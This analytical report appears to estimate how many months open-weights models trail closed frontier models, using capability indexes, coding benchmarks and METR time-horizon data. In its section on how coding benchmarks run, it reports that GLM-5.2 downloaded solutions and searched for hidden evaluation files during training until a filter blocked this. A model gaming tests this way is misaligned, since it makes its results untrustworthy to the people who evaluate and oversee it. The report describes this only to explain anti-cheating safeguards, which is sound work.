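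scaling01's analysis of Kimi K3, written just after its launch in July 2026, sets out the choices most fully. Closed models come out weeks or months apart, and an open model's score almost never equals one of theirs exactly. The analyst can count from the closed model just above, which gives a shorter lag, or from the one just below, which gives a longer one. Or the analyst can fit smooth lines through many releases and measure the distance between the lines.

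On the Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. The lag was therefore between 1.2 and 1.6 months, and scaling01 put it at about 1.5 by interpolation. Fitting lines instead gave a lag of 2.9 months.

Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the available test results. This put the model between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March. The lag was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months, with the interpolated value near the top of that range. Epoch later gave Kimi K3 a score of 157.33, almost two points higher but still between the same two closed models. The range is therefore unchanged, but the interpolated lag drops to about 4.9 months.

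| Scale | Method | Kimi K3's lag, counted to 16 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Closed models just above and below | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Progress Index | First closed model at or above (from Raschka's figure) | 2.8 months |
| ECI | Closed models just above and below | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| ECI | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |

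scaling01 prefers the trend lines, because they treat both sides alike and a single odd release has little influence on them. The drawback is that they hide a real break in the trend. If Kimi K3 was a lasting improvement on earlier Chinese models, its 6.1-month trend lag partly describes its predecessors. The lines also belong to countries, so they compare all the leading Chinese models with all the leading American ones, including some Chinese models that were never open.

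Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of index. At the time, Kimi K3's strengths, agent tasks and short coding problems, made up 58% of the Intelligence Index by scaling01's count. The ECI includes research mathematics, on which Kimi K3 did badly. The lower figures are probably more accurate for someone choosing a coding model, but neither index measures agentic coding alone.

Some commentators estimated an even shorter lag. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, an article by the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thought Kimi K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months. Kimi K3 came out only a week after GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored lower on the Intelligence Index, according to the same article, so the week between their launches doesn't measure the lag in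 capability.

### Looking forward

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 asked when Chinese models would match Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model Dario Amodei had in mind when he gave his estimate of six to twelve months. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score either, so scaling01 converted its score on a similar Anthropic scale to about 161 ECI points, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166.

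Kimi K3, at 155.5, was then 5.5 points short of Mythos Preview's 161. Moonshot's models had been improving by 13.8 points a year, so 5.5 points would take about 4.8 months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 3.3 months earlier, on 7 April, which makes the total lag about eight months. Moonshot's fitted line gives 8.6 months, because Kimi K3 scored slightly above the line, and Z.ai's gives 8.8. The line for the leading Chinese models as a group doesn't reach 161 until 7 March 2027, 11 months after the announcement.

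These forecasts have wide 90% intervals, from 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai alone and from 8.7 to 14.4 months for the whole group. Neither interval accounts for uncertainty in the score of 161.

The forward-looking figures are longer than the backward-looking ones mainly because open models improve more slowly than the frontier. Anthropic's models had been gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included, or 18 without it. Anthropic gains 5.5 points in 2.6 months at the higher rate, while Moonshot takes 4.8 months at its own rate. The backward-looking lag is the gap in points divided by the frontier's rate of improvement, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the open models' rate.

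The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. The range of 8.6 to 11 months is counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Counted from Kimi K3's launch in July, the remaining wait was 5.3 to 7.7 months. A company that wants to know how long it has to repair its software needs the remaining wait, because the longer figure overstates the time left by about three months.

### Models that have not been released

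All these lags use the dates on which models became available, but developers have their models earlier than that. scaling01 reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, its employees could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it 42 days later. The public first got a model of about that level on 9 June, when Anthropic released Fable 5. Any of these three dates could count as when the closed frontier reached this level, and the first and last are 105 days apart. The version employees used in February may not have been the finished one.

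Mythos Preview does not change the backward-looking lag of Kimi K3, which scored well below it. That lag depends on when an American developer first had internal use of a model as good as Kimi K3. On the ECI, GPT-5.4 Pro matched Kimi K3, and it came out 133 days earlier. If OpenAI had been using GPT-5.4 Pro internally for 42 days before releasing it, the lag between the two companies would be 175 days, assuming Moonshot released Kimi K3 as soon as it was ready.

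That condition is important, because a delay on the open side works the other way:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

If both sides wait equally long before releasing a model, the delays cancel out and the published lag is right. scaling01 thinks American companies wait longer because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests that this could add another month to the lag. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low, since the leading closed developers don't always release their best models.

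Frontier developers may now be holding back more than before. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, open models would catch up with the public frontier, and the measured lag would shrink towards zero even if the companies' internal lead was growing. The measured lag would still be the right one for a programmer choosing between available models, but a government trying to judge which country has the most capable AI would need to know when companies first had each model internally, and those dates are mostly secret.

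Open developers also have unreleased models, at least for short periods. Moonshot was running Kimi K3.1 Pro for customers twelve days before it published the weights, and must have finished training it even earlier. The published version may also be weaker in some areas than what Moonshot could have released. Maier reports that the company measured the model's ability to write working attacks on software and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same decision.

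Alibaba's closed Qwen models can also be slightly ahead of the best open ones. When Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus on 31 March 2026, only through an API, the best open-weights model was Kimi K2.5. In Epoch AI's May data, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.08, less than a point above Kimi K2.5. GLM-5.1 passed both a week after Qwen's release, so this case hardly affects the lag.

The overall effect of the delays is unknown because it depends on how long companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai keep their models internal. Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag shows how large the effect could be. If Fable 5.1 spent 42 days in internal use, as Mythos Preview did, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's only delay was the twelve days between its launch and the release of its weights, the lag between the finished models was 94 days. If Moonshot instead had the finished model for 42 days before releasing the weights, the lag was still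 64 days.

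## What software engineering benchmarks show

The general indexes mix coding with physics, exam questions and office work. Benchmarks made up only of software tasks are more relevant to developers, but their results vary. On several, including some with very long tasks, the best open-weights models match or beat closed models. On FrontierCode 2.0, one of the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 49.1% and the best open-weights model scores 28%.

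### How a coding benchmark runs

A benchmark author could turn the Tokyo shop's date fault into a test task by copying the project as it was before the repair into a container, an isolated environment that holds the code and everything needed to run it. Every model would then start from the same files. The author would also write an instruction, such as "orders placed just after midnight appear under the previous day", and set a limit on time, steps or tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and produce).

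Hidden tests determine the result. Some fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. In the Tokyo task, one of these would check that an order placed at half past midnight appears under the right day. Others, like the test for the monthly sales report, passed before the change and must still pass. When the model stops or reaches the limit, the benchmark software runs all these tests, and the model usually gets credit only if every one passes. The pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes this way.

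The tests have to stay hidden because models look for them. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that during training, GLM-5.2 downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched the file system for the evaluation files. Its developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had to add a filter that blocked such commands. Independent testers also watch for this kind of cheating. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives zero to an attempt that would have passed but broke the rules.

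A model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so Artificial Analysis averages three attempts per task. That does not help with a second source of error, the small number of tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.1, one of the tests it runs, has 66 tasks, so each is worth 1.5 percentage points. If the tasks are a random sample of n from a wider range of work, the standard error of a pass rate p is

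√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for a model that passes 67% of 66 tasks is 5.8 points. The error in the difference between two models is usually smaller than it would be if their scores were independent, because both attempt the same tasks and tend to fail the same ones. Still, a lead of a point or two on such a test is very weak evidence that one model is better.

### What hidden tests miss

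A test suite can accept a wrong solution. Suppose a Tokyo server's clock is nine hours behind, so every order placed between midnight and 9 a.m. gets the wrong date. If the suite tests only an order placed at 12:30 a.m., a model could pass by correcting the first hour after midnight and leaving the other eight broken. Test suites also sometimes reject correct solutions. If a hidden test calls a function by a name that the instructions never mentioned, it will reject a correct repair that uses another name.

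Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that older coding benchmarks often make both errors, and that even a correct verdict covers only whether the code works. A fix can pass every test and still duplicate an existing function, ignore the project's conventions or change unrelated files. Maintainers would reject such a fix, and the research group METR found that they would not have accepted many of the changes that pass SWE-bench.

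FrontierCode, which Lu and colleagues built at Cognition, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a model's change. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. They listed the faults that would make them refuse a change, and any one of these faults reduces the task's score to zero. Other changes get a weighted score on the remaining criteria, which include style and the quality of the model's own tests. By Cognition's own measurement, this method accepts wrong solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a coding agent, Devin, but it has published more about its grading than most.

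### From single repairs to whole projects

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test through 2025. It has 500 tasks based on problems that users reported in open-source Python projects, and OpenAI had people check each one. Moonshot reported 65.8% for Kimi K2 in July 2025 and 71.3% for Kimi K2 Thinking in November. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* places the newer model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. In February 2026 another Chinese company, MiniMax, reported 80.2% for its open-weights model M2.5, 0.7 points below the 80.9% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5. All of these scores are self-reported.

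OpenAI stopped using the benchmark that same month, saying that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Open models therefore caught up on the benchmark at about the time it stopped being informative.

The data company Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement. Z.ai reported 62.1% for GLM-5.2, up from 58.4% for GLM-5.1. Moonshot's published comparisons for Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro leave out both SWE-bench tests, so it is hard to track the best open models on either.

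In Terminal-Bench, run by the Laude Institute, the model works through a command line on repairs and other tasks. One task from version 4.0, reproduced in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. Hidden tests first check that the new code gives the same answers as the old, then time it on random networks of 300 points. To pass, the new code must be at least 5,000 times as fast as the old.

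On the earlier version 2.1, the leading models were nearly tied in July 2026. Moonshot AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8%, Kimi K3 at 88.3%, Claude Fable 5 at 88.0% and GLM-5.2 at 82.7%. OpenAI measured Sol and Moonshot measured Kimi K3. Only the Fable 5 score, which comes from Artificial Analysis, is independent.

The tie ended with version 4.0. Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3 at 13% on that version (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Kimi K3.1 Pro, which followed K3 by three months, scored 67%, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had tested. Moonshot's own figures put K3.1 Pro at 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

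Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 13% for Kimi K3, a rise that is hard to explain as a general improvement in programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, which is practice on tasks after the initial training on text. The same change raised the score on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only from 59% to 61%. Kimi K3 may have been failing Terminal-Bench 4.0 for some narrower reason that the extra practice fixed, such as poor handling of the tight limits on the test's tasks. Whatever the reason, an open model went from far behind the frontier to level with it on this test in one release.

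Other benchmarks use much longer tasks. FrontierSWE consists of open-ended engineering projects that take from a few hours to dozens of hours. SWE-Marathon's tasks include building a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds an existing program from scratch, and hidden tests check whether the copy behaves like the original. Epoch AI's MirrorCode works on the same principle.

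Kimi K3 did well on all three tests that Moonshot reported. It scored 81.2 on FrontierSWE, behind Fable 5's 86.6 but ahead of Sol's 71.3. On SWE-Marathon it came first with 42.0, against 40.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench it scored 77.8 to Sol's 77.6. Kimi models had improved quickly on ProgramBench. LabIndex's *Kimi K2.7 Code* lists self-reported scores of 48.3 for Kimi K2.6, released in April, and 53.6 for the coding model that followed it.

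FrontierSWE scores need some care because they are relative. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 with a score of 74.4, one point behind Opus 4.8. By mid-July, GLM-5.2 had 67.3 and Opus 4.8 had 66.7, although neither model had changed. Stronger models had joined the list in the meantime, and the benchmark's "dominance score" presumably depends on how a model does against the others listed.

ProgramBench scores changed more drastically between Moonshot's two releases. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site IT Home, reproduces Moonshot's October comparison, which lists 31.5 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.0 for Opus 5.5 and 53.5 for Fable 5.1. The new model's score is less than half its predecessor's, probably because the two tables use different measures. The July figures seem to be the average share of hidden tests passed, and the October figures the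 share of programs that pass all or nearly all their tests. A rebuilt program that passes 90 of 100 tests would count as 0.9 under the first measure and might count as zero under the second. If so, open models were about as good as closed ones at getting most of a program right, but only about half as good at finishing one.

FrontierCode 2.0 appeared in October 2026. Compared with version 1.1, its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines, and it has 43% more criteria that can cause a change to be rejected. Many of these criteria check for thoroughness. For example, if the Tokyo project made the same date mistake in its invoices, a good programmer would notice and fix that too without being told. Cognition contrasts this with Terminal-Bench, whose instructions state everything the tests will check.

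The next table has the best open and closed results on each test. A dash means the value is unconfirmed.

| Benchmark | Best open-weights model | Best closed model | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, early 2026 | MiniMax M2.5, 80.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, 80.9 | self-reported |
| SWE-bench Pro, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, 62.1 | – | self-reported |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 | self-reported |
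| FrontierSWE, July 2026 | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | Kimi self-reported, Fable independent |
| DeepSWE, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 77.0 | Claude Opus 5.5, 74.2 | Moonshot's comparison |
| SWE-Marathon, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 51.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 46.3 | Moonshot's comparison |
| ProgramBench, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31.5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 65.0 | Moonshot's comparison |
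| Terminal-Bench 4.0, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 65.7 | Claude Opus 5.5, 66.4 | Moonshot's comparison |
| FrontierCode 2.0, autumn 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 28 | Claude Fable 5.2, 49.1 | Kimi independent, Fable self-reported |

Moonshot's comparisons combine its own runs with scores that others published. DeepSWE, another set of repository tasks, generally involves larger changes than the first version of FrontierCode. The Fable 5.2 result is from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the same test, Artificial Analysis scored Opus 5.5 at 46% and Cognition scored it at 45.5%, so results from different testers are probably comparable here.

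Where others have run the same tests, their results support Moonshot's scores for its own models. Artificial Analysis got a higher result for Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0 than Moonshot did, and the official DeepSWE leaderboard lists Kimi K3 at 67.3%, close to Moonshot's 67.5%. The conditions under which the rival models ran are a bigger concern.

### The lag on individual benchmarks

Dated scores also give a backward-looking lag for each benchmark. The table uses only the closed models in Moonshot's comparisons, so including an older model that Moonshot left out could make some lags longer. The last two columns show the lag to each Kimi model's launch and to the release of its weights.

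| Benchmark | Open-weights model | First closed model at that score | Lag at launch | Lag at release of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Marathon | Kimi K3, 42.0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Kimi K3, 88.3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, a week before Kimi K3 | 7 days | 18 days |
| DeepSWE | Kimi K3, 67.5 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 37 days | 48 days |
| FrontierSWE | Kimi K3, 81.2 | Claude Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 37 days | 48 days |
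| ProgramBench, October measure | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 31.5 | Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026, or earlier | at least 52 days | at least 64 days |

Kimi K3's lags on these benchmarks are all shorter than its lag of more than four months on Epoch's index, and none is near six months. But a small difference in score can change the lag on a single benchmark a lot. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 scored 0.3 points below Kimi K3, a gap much smaller than one task. If that counts as a match, the lag at launch is 37 days instead of 7. On DeepSWE, GPT-5.5 scored half a point below Kimi K3. Counting that as a match would make the lag at least seven weeks, because GPT-5.5 had been available for at least that long when Kimi K3 came out.

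By October, open-weights models no longer trailed closed ones on DeepSWE. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 75.5%, both scored higher than any closed model in Moonshot's comparison. Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, below the older Fable 5's 70.0% in July, another sign that the test no longer separated the leading models well.

Kimi K3.1 Pro led Terminal-Bench 4.0 on the day it launched, according to Artificial Analysis, but Moonshot's own score put it just behind Opus 5.5. The lag on Moonshot's score is almost certainly under 52 days, because Raschka counted Kimi's general lag as 52 days from the release of Fable 5.1 and would have counted from Opus 5.5 if it had come out first.

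Among the tests that aim to resemble ordinary software work, FrontierCode 2.0 has the largest gap between open and closed models, at 21 points. The test is too new to convert that gap into a reliable time lag. Cognition's published comparison covers only eight recent models, so finding out when closed models first reached 28% would require running the test on closed models from earlier in 2026. Even a rough estimate would be useful, because the gap could represent a lag of anywhere from a few months to most of a year.

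### Harder tasks and longer tasks

Lu and colleagues report scores on the first version of FrontierCode for all 150 tasks, the 100 hardest and the 50 hardest, which helps show whether open models fall further behind as tasks get harder. Kimi K2.6, then the best open model, scored 37%, 16% and 3.8% respectively. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8%, 34.3% and 13.4%.

These sets overlap, which hides part of the pattern, but subtraction separates them into three groups of 50. In the middle group, for example, Kimi K2.6 scores (2 × 16) − 3.8, or about 28%.

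| Group of 50 tasks | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi's score as a share of Opus's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 79% | 87% | 91% |
| Middle | 28% | 55% | 51% |
| Hardest | 4% | 13% | 28% |

The values are approximate because Cognition rounded some scores and used each model's best-scoring effort setting for each set, but the trend is clear. A developer might hardly notice which model did the work on the easiest third, but on the middle third Kimi K2.6 scored about half as high as Opus 4.8.

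The gap also grows in log-odds, from about 0.6 for the easiest group to 1.1 for the middle one and 1.4 for the hardest. However, FrontierCode gives partial credit, which the formula does not strictly allow for.

The change from version 1.1 to version 2.0 had a similar effect on newer models:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
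| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 trailed Opus 5.5 by about 10 points on the old version of FrontierCode and by about 28 on FrontierCode 2.0. Closed weights do not explain much of this change. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and xAI's Grok 4.7 are also closed, and both lost about twice as many points between versions as the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic and OpenAI are well ahead of all other developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weights model, scored 28%, roughly level with Gemini and Grok.

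Longer tasks do not show the same pattern. SWE-Marathon has some of the longest tasks of any coding benchmark, and Kimi K3.1 Pro leads it. FrontierCode's first version had smaller code changes than DeepSWE, yet it was harder for models, and open models did worse on it. The amount of code therefore seems to matter less than how much a model must work out for itself and how strictly the work is graded. This fits Lambert's argument that open models should stay close in coding because developers can train on any task a computer can check. Such training suits fully specified tasks, like those in Terminal-Bench, better than tasks that depend on a maintainer's unstated preferences.

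ProgramBench does not quite fit this explanation. The original program defines correct behaviour and a computer can check every test, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by more than 30 points on the October measure. Failing to reproduce every behaviour may be a separate weakness from misjudging what a maintainer wants. A list of the tests each model failed would help show whether the two are separate, but Moonshot's comparison gives only the totals.

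### How harness, effort and budget move a score

A model's published score depends on the harness, effort setting and limits used in the test. When the leading models are nearly tied, changing any of these can change their ranking.

The harness sometimes has little effect on scores. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in Moonshot's own harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3% in mini-SWE-agent, a much simpler one. On Moonshot's internal coding test, it scored 73.7% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 72.9% in Kimi Code. GLM-5.2 has two published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 81% in Z.ai's main comparison and 82.7% in Claude Code. The 1.7-point difference is twice the spread among the three leading models on the same test.

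A badly matched harness can do much more damage. Kimi K3 reasons before each action, and Moonshot trained it with all its earlier reasoning in context at every later step, so the harness has to send that reasoning back in full. Many harnesses keep only the answers and tool calls to save space. With such a harness, Kimi K3 would get a history unlike any in its training, and a tester unaware of this requirement could conclude that the model loses track of long jobs.

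Effort settings can have larger effects. Claude Opus 5.5's scores on the Intelligence Index differ by 23 points between its highest and lowest settings. GLM-5.2 gets nearly all of its performance at its "High" setting, and "Max" uses far more tokens for a very small improvement. Comparisons at the highest setting are therefore relevant to users who are willing to pay for it.

Token limits favour models that need fewer tokens. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8 scored higher. If a task takes GPT-5.5 100,000 tokens and Opus 4.8 400,000, a limit of 200,000 makes Opus 4.8 fail a task it can do. Time limits have the same effect on slow models, and an open model's speed depends on who hosts it. Moonshot sells a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it describes as equally capable and two to three times as fast, which could finish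 more work within a time limit.

Some of the closed models' scores also include work by other models. When Fable 5's safety system flags a request as risky, such as one that resembles hacking, a weaker model can take over. This happened on 35% of tasks in Moonshot's SWE-Marathon run, where Fable 5 scored 35.0 and Kimi K3 scored 42.0. If all of those tasks scored zero, and Fable 5 would have done as well on them as on the rest, it would have scored about 54 without the handovers. That assumption is extreme, but Fable 5 would still lead under a much milder one. Developers who use Fable 5 for such work get the same handovers, so 35.0 may be a fair measure of the product even if it understates the model's ability.

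The same run combines scores from different sources. Moonshot adapted the tasks that involve graphics processors to its own hardware, Nvidia's H20 chip, and measured Opus 4.8 at 40.0. For GLM-5.2 it copied Z.ai's published score of 13.0, about a third of Opus 4.8's. In Z.ai's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored half as much as Opus 4.8, which puts Opus 4.8 at about 26. The apparent gap between the two models grew from about 13 points to 27 because the tests were run differently.

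Small leads on Terminal-Bench, DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon are therefore poor evidence about which side is ahead. The gap on FrontierCode 2.0 is stronger evidence. Artificial Analysis ran Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 132 tasks, and the 18-point difference is about three times its standard error, even without accounting for both models having attempted the same tasks.

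## How open models do on long autonomous tasks

Unlike coding benchmarks, METR's tests measure how large a job a model can finish alone, based on how long a skilled person would need for the same job. But METR has tested few open-weights models, and its update log up to May 2026 lists none after November 2025. Newer evidence on long tasks comes mostly from tests of hacking ability, which put open models roughly four to seven months behind the frontier.

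### How METR measures task length

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times is the task's length.
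2. A model attempts each task six times inside a harness, within a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then look for runs that passed by cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In symbols,

p = σ(β[log₂ h − log₂ t])

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the formula behind the capability indexes, except that a task's difficulty comes from a clock instead of from models' scores.

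Suppose a closed model has a horizon of 4 hours and an open one a horizon of 2.3 hours, and β is 0.6 for both:

| Time a person needs | Closed model (h = 4 hours) | Open model (h = 2.3 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 87% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 16% |

The closed model's horizon is 1.74 times as long, but the success rates differ by only 5 to 12 percentage points. Detecting a gap that small requires many tasks, and long tasks are scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. With 31 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about nine percentage points. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and used estimates for the rest.

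A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so a developer who knows the code might need much less than four hours.

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If messy work shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, the ratio between open and closed models' horizons stays the same. The FrontierCode results suggest that open models' horizons may shrink more.

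### Small errors over many steps

Long tasks magnify small differences between models. If a job has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability s, and a single failure ruins the job, then the chance of finishing is sⁿ:

| Steps in the job | 99% success per step | 97% success per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 50 | 61% | 22% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% |

A model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 97% right would score almost the same on a test of single questions, but over 50 steps the first finishes almost three times as often. Its chance of finishing falls to 50% at 69 steps, compared with 23 steps for the second. Cutting the error rate to a third therefore makes this horizon three times as long. By the same arithmetic, a horizon 1.74 times as long requires only a small advantage per step, such as 99% against 98.3%.

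METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, similarly observed that real agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step.

Real tasks don't follow the formula exactly. A model can recover from a mistake it notices, as in the Tokyo example, where an old test exposed a fault in the first repair. Steps also differ in difficulty. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, so if all two-hour tasks consisted of similar, independent steps, it would have passed each of them roughly half the time. Many of its failures were therefore not due to chance, and more attempts would not have fixed them.

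### Which open models METR has measured

METR's log has entries for DeepSeek-R1 in March 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and some Qwen models in June, gpt-oss-120b in August and Kimi K2 Thinking on 19 November. Between then and 8 May 2026, METR added eight new closed models and no open ones. The log therefore has no entry for Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, two of the leading open-weights models of that spring. METR publishes a time horizon for each model but does not calculate from these how far open models trail closed ones.

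Part of the reason is that an evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and METR tends to prioritize evaluations that help it assess the risks of autonomous AI. For open models, METR also has to find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and, because some of its tasks are private, retains no data.

All the open models in the log were also added before January 2026, when METR introduced its current set of tasks. METR then re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models. It left some out partly because they were far from the frontier when released, which may well be true of most of the open models.

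The new tasks soon became too easy for the best closed models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

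METR published a larger revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

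Open-ended tasks could change the lag as well as the horizons. If open developers train mainly on work that a computer can check, their models could look close to the frontier on METR's older tasks and fall further behind on the new ones. A small Epoch AI trial suggests that open models also have trouble with checkable tasks. Epoch tested models on its own office work, with one attempt at each of 11 tasks. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weights models struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

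### From task length to months

Mozilla did convert METR's data into a lag, which it put at 4.4 months. If closed models' horizons double every few months, the ratio of two horizons shows how many doublings separate them:

lag = doubling time × log₂(ratio of horizons)

Mozilla's doubling time for closed models is 5.5 months, and its ratio is 1.74. The base-2 logarithm of 1.74 is about 0.8, which gives a lag of 5.5 × 0.8 = 4.4 months. This only shows that the figures are consistent, because Mozilla calculated the ratio from the lag.

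Mozilla calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and the result is much less certain than its decimal places suggest. Mozilla used a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, so a ratio of 1.74 implies an open-model horizon of about 6.9 hours. Even if 6.9 hours is exactly right, the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the open model could be anywhere from 18 months behind to two months ahead. A trend line through many models is steadier than a comparison of two, but it also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's new tasks, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, which is equivalent to 3.5 months of progress at Mozilla's doubling time.

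An error that multiplies all time horizons by the same factor does not affect the lag, because the ratio between horizons stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

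The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which seems false for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models, using the data to estimate how a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

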